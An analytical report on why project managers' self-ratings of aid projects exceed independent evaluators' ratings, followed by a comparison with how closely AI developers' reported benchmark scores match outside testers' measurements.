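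### Who commissions the evaluation

The Australian reform brought in outside reviewers and, at the same time, had a central unit commission their reviews. Wood and Howes cannot say which change mattered more. Research on the UN suggests that it matters more who commissions the reviews.

UN organisations often hire outside experts to write their evaluations. Sometimes the central evaluation unit commissions the work, and sometimes the country office or department that ran the activity does. In *Institutional design and biases in evaluation reports by international organizations*, Eckhard, Jankauskas and Leuschner compared 1,082 reports that nine UN organisations published between 2012 and 2020. Most of the reports give no overall grade, so the researchers used a language model to classify nearly a million sentences as positive, negative or neutral, with 89% accuracy. They then calculated what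 share of the positive and negative sentences were positive.

In executive summaries, the share of favourable sentences averaged 55% when an operating unit had commissioned the report and 46% when the central unit had. The difference was still 9 points when the researchers compared reports within the same organisation and adjusted for the year. That amounts to five or six more favourable sentences in a typical 60-sentence summary. The difference was only about 5 points in the main text, so the slant was greater in the summaries, which busy officials are most likely to read.

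Formal control over the evaluation system made no clear difference to how positive the summaries were. In some of these organisations the member states decide the evaluation unit's budget, leadership and agenda, and in others the management does. Summaries averaged 51% positive where member states had control and 54% where management did, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

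Some of the 9-point difference may reflect what the two kinds of client choose to evaluate. Operating units may commission more studies of single projects, which tend to succeed more often than organisation-wide strategies. The difference shrinks to 5 points in a model that controls for the type of activity and features of the organisation. Another limitation is that Eckhard and colleagues measured tone, and a politely worded report can still reach damning conclusions. Random assignment would provide stronger evidence, as in an experiment with pollution auditors in India, but none of these aid studies used it.

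If the client matters this much, hiring an outside firm to test an AI model may not make the results much more candid when the team that built the model picks the firm and manages the contract. But the effect is unlikely to be the same size as in the Australian projects, because those ratings were judgements on a coarse scale, with many projects just above the pass mark.

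## Why do self-evaluations come out higher?

Managers have reasons to make their projects look good, and people tend to overrate their own work even when they have nothing to gain. Evaluators lower ratings when evidence is missing, and they disagree with managers about how to apply the rating rules. Missing evidence is the best documented of these four causes. It contributed to 70% of the downgrades in a World Bank sample, and it can produce a gap even when everyone is honest.

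### What staff gain from a good rating

The World Bank's *Behind the Mirror* (2016) is the most detailed study of these incentives. For it, the bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) interviewed 110 managers, staff and consultants, held workshops, ran a focus group with eight experienced validators, and analysed samples of completion reports and validations. IEG had a conflict of interest, since it overrules staff ratings and helped to design the system. It hired outside consultants to code the interviews, and says it kept only findings that several independent sources supported.

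Among interviewees, 78% said that staff had no incentive to evaluate their work candidly, or had an incentive not to, and 40% described incentives against reporting problems that might look like failure. Of the 41 people who discussed rewards, 31 said that nobody got credit for rescuing a troubled project or for writing an honest, careful evaluation. Admitting that a project was going badly was described as "exposing one's dirty laundry". Some teams left out critical issues or chose their evidence selectively to defend a rating against IEG. The interviews show that staff felt this pressure, but not how many ratings it changed.

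IEG blames the bank's excessive focus on ratings, its greater attention to how much it lends than to what the loans achieve, and the low value staff place on learning from self-evaluations.

The focus on lending volume has the longest history. In 1992 an internal task force examined the World Bank's portfolio after results worsened. According to the bank's summary of the task force's findings, known as the Wapenhans report, staff gained more visibility from processing new loans than from managing the projects afterwards. Some staff saw the ratings in supervision reports as judgments of themselves, and managers pressed for generous ratings to keep down the number of "problem projects".

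The bank then introduced regular portfolio monitoring, automatic flags for troubled projects and, in 1994, a new kind of completion report. Evaluators had reviewed the old reports before the board saw them but validated the new ones afterwards, so the self-rating and the evaluators' rating could now differ on the record. The incentives changed less, though. Thirty years after the Wapenhans report, World Bank IEG wrote that the bank still faced pressure to lend and disburse, and that staff still advanced their careers by taking projects to the board.

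Pressure to lend raises ratings indirectly, by giving teams little reason to spend time on monitoring. They then reach the end of a project with weak data and nothing to contradict a favourable account. Staff also see little use for completion reports. In an earlier IEG survey, only 23% of project leaders said they drew on them to a substantial extent when preparing new projects, compared with 50% for documents produced by clients. Consultants often do most of the writing, and if nobody expects to learn from a report, its main purpose is to defend a rating.

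The focus on ratings can also push self-ratings down. In 1992 World Bank managers were pushing ratings up. By 2016 managers were also tracking disconnects between teams' and evaluators' ratings, on a dashboard that showed success rates too. They wanted projects to get at least the lowest passing grade, but they also wanted to avoid downgrades, so they sometimes advised teams to propose a lower rating than the team thought the project deserved. The World Bank's measured gap may therefore understate how much more highly teams think of their projects than evaluators do.

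A disconnect has milder consequences for staff at the African Development Bank. AfDB (2020), an evaluation of the bank's self-evaluation system, found that the bank's annual results report used managers' ratings because validated ratings were not ready in time. The evaluators suspect that the risk of a disconnect does little to encourage candour, possibly because few people pay attention to validations. In an earlier survey of 128 staff, 55% disagreed that incentives favoured accurate reporting and credible scores.

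The gap is most striking in ratings of the bank's own performance, which staff rate separately from the project's. In completion reports for 137 public-sector projects that closed in 2016 and 2017, staff rated the bank's performance unsatisfactory on two projects, while validators did so on 30. Staff were also easier on borrowers, but the difference was smaller. They rated the borrower's performance poor on 22 projects, compared with 45 for validators. Neither the bank's rating nor the borrower's counts towards a project's overall grade, so a wish to see the project pass can't explain these differences. AfDB attributes them to staff equating the bank's performance with their own and wanting to stay on good terms with borrowers.

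If staff were simply lenient in general, they would have softened both ratings about equally. They were much more lenient about their own side, which suggests self-protection. But this is also consistent with a sincere belief that they had done their part and that the problems came from elsewhere.

### Optimism without a motive

Ken Chomitz, in World Bank IEG's *Selfies in Evaluation*, distinguishes bias caused by incentives from bias that arises because it is hard for anyone to be dispassionate about their own work. The second kind is hard to measure, because an optimist and a manager hiding bad news will give the same project the same rating.

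Ratings made during a project offer some evidence. World Bank team leaders report every six months on whether their project is likely to achieve its objectives. A 2014 analysis by Patricia Geli, Aart Kraay and Hoveida Nobakht, cited by the World Bank, compared these forecasts with IEG's eventual ratings. In the first quarter of a project's life, team leaders identified 3% of the projects that IEG would later rate unsatisfactory, and in the second quarter they identified 17%. A simple statistical model using only facts available early on identified between 40% and 46%.

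Most of the model's predictive power came from the quality of the country's policies and institutions and from the team leader's record on other projects. The leaders knew far more than that about their own projects and still missed most of the failures. This is consistent with optimism, because people who concentrate on the details of their own plan tend to neglect how similar plans have turned out.

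There are two reasons for caution. First, a leader who raises a flag can expect pointed questions and extra work, often without extra help, so some leaders probably saw trouble and kept quiet. Second, the percentages count only the failures each method caught and leave out false alarms, and a model that raised more false alarms would also catch more failures.

Other evidence suggests that the higher ratings are sincere. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2015* found signs of sunk-cost bias among the bank's staff, a tendency to continue with something because they had already put a lot into it. In IEG's workshops, about 45 volunteers played a game in which they planned and ran fictional projects. They too tended to recognise problems too late to fix them, although their careers did not depend on the result. However, the game was not designed to measure optimism, and IEG attributed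 the late recognition to the timing of the mid-term review.

Many staff also seem to believe the evaluators are wrong. One country manager told IEG that ratings were "too negative" and that projects were often extremely successful. IEG looked at how staff responded to 228 randomly chosen validations. In 124 cases they agreed, had no comment or did not reply. IEG could analyse 74 of the other responses, and 72 of those disputed the ratings. Some of the responses were angry. Anger does not prove sincerity, but it would be odd if so many people were defending ratings they privately thought inflated.

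The World Bank uses the term "candor gap" for an indicator that compares the ratings of current projects with IEG's ratings of recently completed ones. IEG objects to the name because it implies that teams are being insincere, when they may just be too optimistic. The distinction matters because a penalty for disagreeing with the evaluators might make a dishonest manager more candid, but would only teach an optimistic one to report ratings they don't believe.

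### When the evidence is missing

Since 2006, IEG has downgraded projects that have weak evidence of outcomes. It lowered the outcome ratings of 258 (34%) of the World Bank projects that closed in fiscal years 2012 to 2014. IEG later examined a random sample of 105 of these downgrades and found that validators had explicitly cited weak or missing evidence in 70% of them.

Validators often gave more than one reason for a downgrade, so better evidence would not necessarily have prevented all of the 70% in which they cited weak evidence. Without weak evidence, the downgrade rate would have been somewhere between about 10% (if weak evidence was decisive every time validators cited it) and the actual 34% (if it never was).

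A statistical analysis by Estelle Raimondo, part of the same World Bank study, gives a better idea of whether the evidence itself affects ratings. Raimondo compared projects that had good monitoring with otherwise similar projects that had weak monitoring. Where monitoring was "substantial" rather than "modest", evaluators' ratings were about one grade higher on the six-point scale. Ratings by the projects' own managers were also higher, but by less. Good monitoring therefore seems to bring the two ratings closer together, as it should if evaluators penalise gaps in the evidence. The higher ratings from managers suggest that well-monitored projects also tend to be better projects.

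An electricity project in southern Kazakhstan earned IEG's top mark for monitoring. The team tracked the power deficit, the amount of load shedding (deliberate power cuts), the wholesale price of electricity and carbon dioxide emissions. It had starting values for all four when it designed the project, mostly from existing records, so a validator could compare them with the final figures to see what had changed.

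Only 3% of World Bank projects get that mark, and about 30% get one of the top two. Heltberg, who led the team that produced *Behind the Mirror*, noted in *Self-Evaluation and Learning* that the 30% share had not changed in years. He wanted more than better training and templates, because staff have so little incentive to monitor well.

In a sample of 144 World Bank projects, IEG found missing or poor-quality data more often in projects it had rated successful (30%) than in those it had rated unsuccessful (19%), so poor data don't automatically lead to an unsuccessful rating. The unsuccessful projects were more than twice as likely to lack baselines or targets (37% against 16%), and more often had unsuitable indicators (65% against 49%). A team that didn't record traffic speeds before rebuilding a road can't easily show that they improved, however carefully it measures them afterwards.

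The IDB figures for 2025 help to separate poor results from poor reporting. Of the 45 projects with negative effectiveness ratings, 33 (73%) had reporting problems, most often unsuitable indicators or missing data. Of those 33, 25 had also missed outcome targets, while the other eight (18% of the 45) seem to have had no other problem. The 73% is close to the World Bank's 70%, though the IDB figure covers all negative ratings and the World Bank's covers downgrades. The figures suggest that reporting problems usually accompany disappointing results and are less often the only reason for a low rating.

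Counting missing evidence as failure gives teams a reason to measure their results. If evaluators gave teams the benefit of the doubt instead, a team that suspected poor results would do best not to measure them. But under this strict rule, a low rating can mean either that a project failed or that nobody can tell whether it did. According to the World Bank, many people who use the ratings don't seem to realise this.

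The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, avoids some of that confusion. When IEG validates the corporation's advisory projects, it can answer "cannot verify" or "too early to judge". It gave one of those answers for 35% of projects when rating their impact. Those answers are more informative than a failing grade, but they leave the projects without a verdict.

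Sometimes the evidence exists but the validator doesn't have it. Chomitz points out that completion reports rarely include all the evidence for the results they claim, and compares a validator to an auditor who checks a company's balance sheet without looking at the accounts. This would help explain why about half of IDB's initial disagreements in 2025 disappeared after managers supplied missing information and the evaluators looked again.

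### Disputes over method

Managers tend to put more of the blame on the validators. ADB management said in 2025 that validators needed more consistent methods, more openness to rating changes, and a better understanding of each sector's problems and conditions on the ground. Staff at the African Development Bank complain that validators work from a desk and miss the realities of the field. World Bank management wrote in its response to *Behind the Mirror* that even agreed methods leave room for judgement, and that unresolved disagreements normally end in a downgrade.

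ADB's evaluators gave specific reasons for their 2024 downgrades, such as delays and doubts about maintenance. In its reply, management didn't dispute those reasons or name a project that validators had misjudged, and it partly conceded the evaluators' point by promising to help teams present better evidence. Inconsistent validators also couldn't have caused the rise in managers' own ratings, which was the other half of the problem.

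Inconsistency could still be a partial cause, because the absence of upgrades at ADB is only weak evidence that its validators were consistent. ADB's teams declared only three failures in 2024, so random mistakes would have produced few upgrades. Even if validators had changed a third of all ratings at random, there would have been about a 30% chance that none of the three was upgraded.

The World Bank's ratings are a better test because their six-point scale usually leaves room to raise a rating. According to World Bank IEG, validators lower about a third of outcome ratings and raise only 2%. Simple inconsistency would hardly produce such lopsided changes. Either teams inflate their ratings, or validators consistently apply a stricter standard.

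Managers' complaint that desk reviewers don't see conditions on the ground can also be tested. If reviewers were too harsh for that reason, visiting a project should usually raise its rating. Chomitz reports that when IEG did detailed field evaluations, it lowered 23% of the ratings from the validation stage and raised 8%. The comparison is imperfect because IEG doesn't choose projects for these visits at random, and some projects may have got better or worse after they closed.

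Managers have a stronger case when they object to the rating rules. The African Development Bank averages four criteria, each scored from 1 to 4, and counts an average of 2.5 or higher as satisfactory. By that standard, the gap for the 137 projects was 15 points. If the pass mark were 3, the same scores would produce a gap of 39 points, because validators gave 56 projects an average between 2.5 and 2.9, while staff gave only 25 projects an average in that range.

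A four-point scale also has no middle rating for a middling project. AfDB found that staff typically lean towards "satisfactory" for such projects and validators towards "unsatisfactory". Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a project and still rate it differently.

The World Bank's official measure of disagreement compares two slightly different ratings: the team's last progress rating, which concerns the project's objectives, and IEG's final rating, which also covers relevance and efficiency. If a project met its objectives at an unreasonable cost, the team's satisfactory rating and IEG's unsatisfactory one could both be honest.

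Managers and evaluators can also disagree about what a rating should reward. The banks judge projects against formal objectives, so a war or natural disaster can cause a failing grade however well the team responded. Heltberg suggested taking more account of such shocks to make the system seem fairer. At IDB, some teams adapted their activities to new circumstances but kept the original objectives because formally revising them was so complicated, and their projects lost marks for relevance. A manager could reasonably call adapting the activities good management, but an evaluator following the guidelines has to ask whether they still fit the objectives the board approved.

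### The gap that honest people would leave

Suppose that a bank completes 100 projects and that 75 of them work. The teams know this from being there and say so truthfully. For 12 of the 75, however, they have no data that would convince an outsider, and the validators, who are just as truthful, follow the rules and fail them. The rating gap is 12 points, close to ADB's average before 2024, and nobody has exaggerated anything. (The numbers are invented.)

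Even if all staff were scrupulously honest, sincere optimism would widen that gap, and so would disputes about borderline projects or about what counts as success. Incentives would still matter too, because people who get ahead by starting new projects will collect less evidence about old ones. Honesty would eliminate only the deliberate shading of ratings. The interviews suggest that such shading is common enough to take seriously, but none of these studies shows how many points of the gap it accounts for.

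The causes probably carry different weights in AI. A road team that forgot to measure traffic in 2015 can't measure it now, whereas a developer that left out a test can often still run it on the same model. Since no office re-rates every AI release, a test missing from a system card doesn't automatically count as a failure. The part of the banks' gap that comes from missing evidence therefore has no direct counterpart when an outsider repeats a test the developer has already reported. Applying the whole gap to such results would overstate how much optimism and incentives are likely to inflate them.

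## Is the independent rating closer to the truth?

The independent rating is probably closer to the truth about whether a project did what it set out to do. When World Bank evaluators study a project again more closely, they lower more of the earlier independent ratings than they raise, so those ratings were probably a little generous rather than too harsh. Neither rating seems to be strong evidence of how much good a project did, because managers and evaluators both judge it against aims that its own designers chose.

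### A simple error model

Each rating can be written as the truth plus two kinds of error:

Managers' rating = truth + managers' bias + noise

Evaluators' rating = truth + evaluators' bias + noise

Bias is a rater's average error, positive for a generous rater and negative for a harsh one. Noise varies at random from project to project and averages out over many of them. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the truth:

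Average gap = managers' bias − evaluators' bias

The managers' bias is the inflation, so:

Inflation = average gap + evaluators' bias

Suppose that managers rate 85 of 100 projects successful and evaluators rate 70 successful. The gap is 15 points whatever the true number is. These figures are invented:

| Projects that truly succeeded | Inflation in managers' ratings | Evaluators' bias | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
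| 80 | 5 | −10 (too harsh) | 15 |
| 70 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 55 | 30 | +15 (too generous) | 15 |

If only 55 projects succeeded, the evaluators rated 15 failed projects as successful, as the managers had. This shared error adds 15 points to both groups' biases, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

The managers are closer to the truth if 80 projects succeeded, and the evaluators are closer if 70 or 55 did. The midpoint between the two ratings is 77.5, so the evaluators are closer unless they are too harsh by more than half the gap.

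Pass-or-fail ratings complicate this slightly because random errors no longer average out. If 80 of 100 projects succeeded and an evaluator misjudged a random tenth of the 100, the evaluator would wrongly fail about eight, wrongly pass about two, and report 74 successes. The bias in a success rate has to include this effect.

### Desk reviews against field evaluations

Validators work mainly from the project team's own documents, so the best available check on them is a later field evaluation of the same project. Chomitz reported that field evaluators at the World Bank lowered 23% of validation ratings and raised 8%. If the field evaluators were closer to the truth, validators rated projects too high on average, and managers inflated their ratings by more than the gap between their ratings and the validators' suggests.

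It is hard to say how much the inflation exceeds the gap. Adding the 8-point fall that Kilby and Michaelowa found to a 15-point gap would put inflation at 23 points, but that would count part of the gap twice, because some of their first ratings were the managers' own.

Bulman and colleagues compared different projects and found no sign that desk reviews were more generous than field evaluations. Eight points therefore looks more like an upper bound than a best estimate.

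Field evaluators could also be biased. Kilby and Michaelowa tested a wide range of geopolitical influences on their ratings, and the Security Council effect was the only sign of bias they found. That is fairly reassuring about politics, but visiting a project doesn't change the standard used to judge it. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *What can we learn from the Independent Evaluation Group's project ratings*, the bank and its evaluators use the same method, assessing each project against its own stated objectives. If those objectives were modest, even an accurate rating can make the project look better than it was.

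### Easy targets

Creating an environmental agency is easier than getting it to reduce pollution. *Why the “Results Agenda” Produces Few Results* (2014) examines how this difference affects the targets that borrowers and World Bank staff agree on. Buntaine, Buch and Parks collected 826 targets from 250 projects that ended between 2003 and 2009 and sorted them into three types. A "form" target requires something to exist, such as offices of Ghana's Environmental Protection Agency in all ten regions. An "action" target requires an agency to do something, such as regularly updating Argentina's forest inventory. A "function" target requires a result, such as a smaller share of Senegal's water going unaccounted for.

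In early 2013 the researchers searched news reports, government websites and agencies' annual reports to see which results had lasted. They found new data for 347 of the targets.

| Type of target | Achieved during the project | Maintained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 76% | 97% |
| Action | 77% | 95% |
| Function | 70% | 59% |

The difference in achievement is small and statistically weak. The difference in persistence is large, and it remains after the researchers control for differences between projects and countries. This is to be expected, because a law stays in force until somebody repeals it, while a water utility has to keep fixing leaks. The researchers could not re-measure more than half of the targets, and if lapsed results leave fewer records, the true shares of results that persisted are lower.

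About four in ten of the functional results that could be checked did not last. A manager and an evaluator who both counted those results as achieved when the project ended would have agreed, but both would have been wrong about the long run.

Buntaine and colleagues argue that a borrower prefers a functional target only if its chance of success multiplied by its benefit is greater than it would be for a form target. If the functional target has a 50% chance of success and the form target has a 90% chance, the functional target has to be worth more than 1.8 times as much. They found that countries that were less likely to achieve functional targets, or more dependent on aid, chose form targets more often, so easy targets were most common where institutions most needed to improve.

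For *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2023*, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group checked whether projects measure the right things. It classified 4,808 indicators from 273 investment projects and judged that 85% of objectives had at least one indicator that fully measured the intended outcome. In a transport project, for example, the share of roads in good condition was a fully adequate indicator of better road access, but the number of condoms distributed was not.

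They did not assess whether the targets were realistic, because they considered it impossible at that scale to compare each one with past trends and similar projects. A project can therefore measure the right thing but set a very low target for it, and readers could not tell from the 85% figure.

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group also found no significant link between a project's efficacy rating and whether its indicators measured outputs, such as people trained, or outcomes, such as better services. Teams that measure only outputs apparently aren't rated lower for it, so they have little reason to measure outcomes, which is harder. But output indicators don't seem to make a good rating easier to get either, since projects that used them didn't score significantly higher.

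One explanation is that the type of indicator is a poor guide to how difficult the target is. For objectives to expand access to services, 74% of the main indicators measured outputs or intermediate outcomes, and the average efficacy score was 3.1 out of 4. For objectives to strengthen institutions, the figures were 67% and 2.8. It is therefore plausible that easy targets inflate ratings, but the argument relies more on incentives than on any measured effect.

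Teams can also make targets easier partway through a project. Of the same 273 projects, 70% revised their indicators or targets, sometimes because the original targets were unrealistic. Evaluators gave 22% of the projects a split rating, which takes both the original and revised targets into account.

The evaluators noticed that earlier revisions brought larger improvements in the efficacy rating, and took this as evidence that timely corrections help projects succeed. The pattern is partly a result of how the rating is calculated, because the old and new targets are weighted by the share of money spent under each. If a team lowers its target after spending 10% of the money, the new target counts for 90% of its rating, compared with only 40% if the team waits until it has spent 60%. Early corrections may well help, but the ratings would show this pattern even if the revisions had no effect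 on the projects' results.

### Ratings and measured impact

If ratings reflect what aid achieves, countries with better-rated projects should have better results. Goldemberg, Jordan and Kenyon (2023), in *Minding the Gap*, tested this with ratings from eight donors. For each country and sector, they averaged the ratings of completed projects, giving larger projects more weight. They checked whether this average helped predict a national outcome, such as primary school enrolment or access to electricity, after allowing for the amount of aid and conditions such as income.

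| Sector | Coefficient on the average rating | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −0.01 | No |
| Health | −0.01 | No |
| Water and sanitation | −0.04 | Yes, but in the wrong direction |
| Energy | −0.02 | No |
| Fiscal management | 0.07 | Yes |

Only in fiscal management, where the outcome was tax revenue as a share of the economy, did better ratings go with better results.

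This test can't show whether managers or evaluators are closer to the truth, because the World Bank's ratings came from its independent office, while Goldemberg and colleagues describe the other seven donors' ratings as summaries of self-evaluations. In a second test, on 1,457 World Bank projects in four sectors, they trained models to predict whether a country's results in a sector would be better than expected five years after a project ended. Given one project followed by better-than-expected results and one followed by worse, the best models ranked them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ratings contributed little to the predictions, much less than the wording of the project's objectives and, once it was available, the completion report.

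So the managers' own reports seem to contain useful information that the summary grade leaves out. The earlier 70% figure comes from projects held out of the training data. The researchers' more striking claim, that the models explain around 70% of the remaining variation in outcomes, deserves less weight because it is based on the training data.

A project that repairs schools in one province can succeed completely without raising national enrolment, so national outcomes may be a poor test of its rating. Goldemberg and colleagues reply that the amount of aid does predict national outcomes, so the ratings should too. They argue that projects with unrelated aims could hide the connection only if their ratings happened to have exactly the opposite relationship with those outcomes.

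That reply goes too far. Ratings of unrelated projects add noise, and enough noise can hide a weak signal even if the noise is unbiased. In education, when the researchers counted only aid from the donors whose ratings they had, the amount of aid did not predict enrolment either, so there was not much of an effect for the ratings to track.

The findings still count against using ratings to measure what aid achieves, but they are weaker evidence that raters misjudge projects. Under an objectives-based method, a team that sets modest objectives and meets them deserves a good rating. The World Bank's method also doesn't account for whether the objectives would have been met without the bank, so a project can get credit for progress that would have happened anyway.

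Ratings and outcomes diverged most for large loans, particularly in countries with weak institutions. Goldemberg and colleagues suggest that teams may have gamed the ratings in those cases, which would fit the easy targets that Buntaine and colleagues found. But the same pattern would appear if projects were well run in countries whose public services were collapsing for other reasons.

### Rules that are too harsh

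Rating rules can also make an independent rating too low. In an example from IDB, its private-sector arm approved a bond in 2020 to help a Uruguayan financial institution expand its green and social lending. Green lending reached its target by value and 88% of its target for the number of loans, an average of 94%. Social lending beat its target for the number of loans but reached only 36% of its target by value, an average of 68%.

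The overall average was 81%, just above the 80% that normally counts as achieving an objective. But the rules give every objective equal weight and require a project to achieve more than half of them. This project achieved only one of its two, so the evaluators rated its effectiveness "partly unsatisfactory".

If the designers had listed the value and the number of green loans as separate objectives, the project would have achieved two out of three and passed with the same loans. A rating shouldn't depend on how the objectives are listed. Still, the institution delivered barely a third of the value of social lending it had planned, so a negative rating isn't absurd. Equal weighting can also be too lenient, since a project can pass by achieving two minor objectives and falling somewhat short on the main one.

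The same rules apply to managers. If managers follow them, a harsh rule lowers both ratings and does not affect the gap between them. A programme to reduce crime in Uruguay may be such a case. The rate of repeat offending fell from 60% to 38%, far better than the target of 55%. But the team had not measured two of the programme's nine indicators and could not show that the programme had caused the change in a third. Managers and evaluators both gave the programme a negative rating for effectiveness.

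When evaluators apply a harsh rule and managers use their own judgement instead, the managers' rating can be closer to the truth. In Haiti, IDB and the government agreed to spend a road grant on a different highway from the one named in the objectives, partly because work on the original road did not meet social and environmental conditions. The evaluators thought the switch was appropriate but still marked the project down on relevance because nobody had formally changed the objective.

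The halfway test gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In 2025, IDB's managers passed 62 of 76 public-sector projects and the evaluators passed 48. The halfway point is 55, so the managers' count was closer to the truth only if the evaluators had failed, on balance, more than seven projects that deserved to pass. Eight projects got negative effectiveness ratings only because of reporting problems. At most 28 of the 45 projects with negative effectiveness ratings failed overall, so if those eight were typical, at most about five of them failed. Even if all five had deserved to pass, the evaluators' count would still have been closer. Other rules may have caused a few more good projects to fail, but any failures that both sides missed would strengthen the case for the evaluators' count.

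### What would count as a benchmark

Measuring either rater's bias directly would require knowing what a project changed. For the Pakistani highways, researchers would need to record traffic speeds and accidents before the work, after it, and again some years later, both on the rebuilt roads and on similar damaged roads that the project left alone. They would have to choose the measures themselves instead of taking them from the loan proposal. To draw conclusions about a whole bank, they would also need a random sample of its projects.

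None of the studies here comes close to showing whether the independent rating is more accurate. Buntaine and colleagues measured results again, which is rare, but they had no comparison group and could find data for only 42% of the targets. Goldemberg and colleagues measured outcomes for whole countries rather than individual projects. In Australia, the case for the consultants' lower scores rested on how carefully they worked and how plausible their results were, with no outside measure of what the projects had achieved.

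Some results are easier to check in AI. A mathematics question has a right answer, and an outsider with access to the same model can repeat the question, although a badly written one would mislead both testers. A safety verdict is harder to check because the developer usually chooses the danger threshold. A reviewer who accepts that threshold can confirm that the model stayed below it without learning whether the threshold was set correctly.

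## How close are AI developers' capability scores to outsiders' measurements?

On a fixed set of exam-style questions, AI developers' scores usually come within two or three percentage points of outsiders'. The differences are much wider on long tasks, where the result depends on the tools and memory the tester provides. Developers also choose which tests to report, so accurate scores can still make a model look better than it is. In tests for dangerous abilities, a low score suits the developer, so the error to look for is a score that understates what the model can do.

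### Eight models on one science test

GPQA Diamond is a test of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts answered these questions correctly, and most non-experts got them wrong. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran the test on one model from each of eight developers and compared its results with published scores. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison is already partly out of date.

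| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
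| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

The differences average +0.7 points, and none is statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from another tester that the company endorsed. The seven scores that developers reported themselves averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's.

Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement is rare, but its method could not have detected a small overstatement. The difference for a single model has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, which means 4 points for Grok 4 and more than 6 for Opus 4.1. Every developer could have added 3 points to its true score and most likely gone undetected. Pooling the seven scores reduces the uncertainty, but an average overstatement of 3 points would still just about fit the data.

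Epoch AI's standard errors also look too wide for comparing its scores with developers'. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which should leave less than a point of random error in the average. Most of the 2-to-3-point standard error must therefore reflect uncertainty about how a model would do on other, similar questions. But both sides used the same 198 questions, so an unusually easy set would raise both scores alike. Comparing the answers question by question might reveal an overstatement of a point or two. Six of the seven real self-reports are higher than Epoch's score, which would happen about one time in 16 if errors in either direction were equally likely.

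The table leaves out a wider gap that Epoch had found earlier, because Epoch took only one model per developer. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch measured 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in test settings, such as prompt wording, which testers often don't publish.

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research fellowship programme SPAR, made a larger but rougher comparison and found a wider average gap. Across 194 pairs of scores on 15 tests, developers' reported scores averaged 5.0 points higher than independent ones, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The gap did not differ significantly between US and Chinese developers.

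That study took its pairs of scores from public databases without re-running the tests, and a language model helped decide which entries referred to the same model and whether the test conditions matched. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, an audit found 27 methodological problems, including a selection of model versions that favoured reasoning models. The same page describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which seems inconsistent with an average of 5. Differences in set-up that the matching missed probably account for some of the 5 points.

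### The same model at 63% and at 99.9%

Set-up affects scores far more when a model has to act over many steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The model plays through a "harness", the software that passes it each screen, gives it tools and controls what it can remember.

Developers sometimes have good grounds for saying that an outsider's test underestimated their model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model scored so badly. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from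 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the foundation that runs the test tried both arrangements on it. These are the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, on games that are not public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | With OpenAI's memory settings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
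| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The best scores in the two columns differ by 37 points. One independent tester produced both, so none of the gap comes from the developer inflating its results. Both scores are fair, but they measure different things. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, while OpenAI's settings are closer to what its customers get.

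Comparing a score from one column with a score from the other is misleading. News reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

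OpenAI's published figure also shows, on a small scale, how picking the best run raises a score. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that a draft of the launch post gave 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort. The final version gave the result from the run at "high" effort, which was 1.3 points higher. A note on the post disclosed that scores were "the maximum at any effort". On a noisier test, the best of six runs could be well above what the model usually achieves.

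Other numbers in that post also changed. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI changed the score it listed for a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, software and run. That could explain many of the edits, but hardly the drop of almost 10 points in Fable's score. Not all of the changes favoured OpenAI, since two of Anthropic's scores on a health test went up.

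The comparison with aid projects fails here because a model has a score only under a particular test set-up. Two honest testers who use different set-ups can therefore get scores 37 points apart. Traffic on a rebuilt road moves at some speed whether or not anyone measures it, so two honest surveyors should get about the same answer.

### Choosing what to publish

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish the best result. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people choose the better of two answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an analysis of that ranking, found that a handful of companies could test several versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't want. It counted 27 versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

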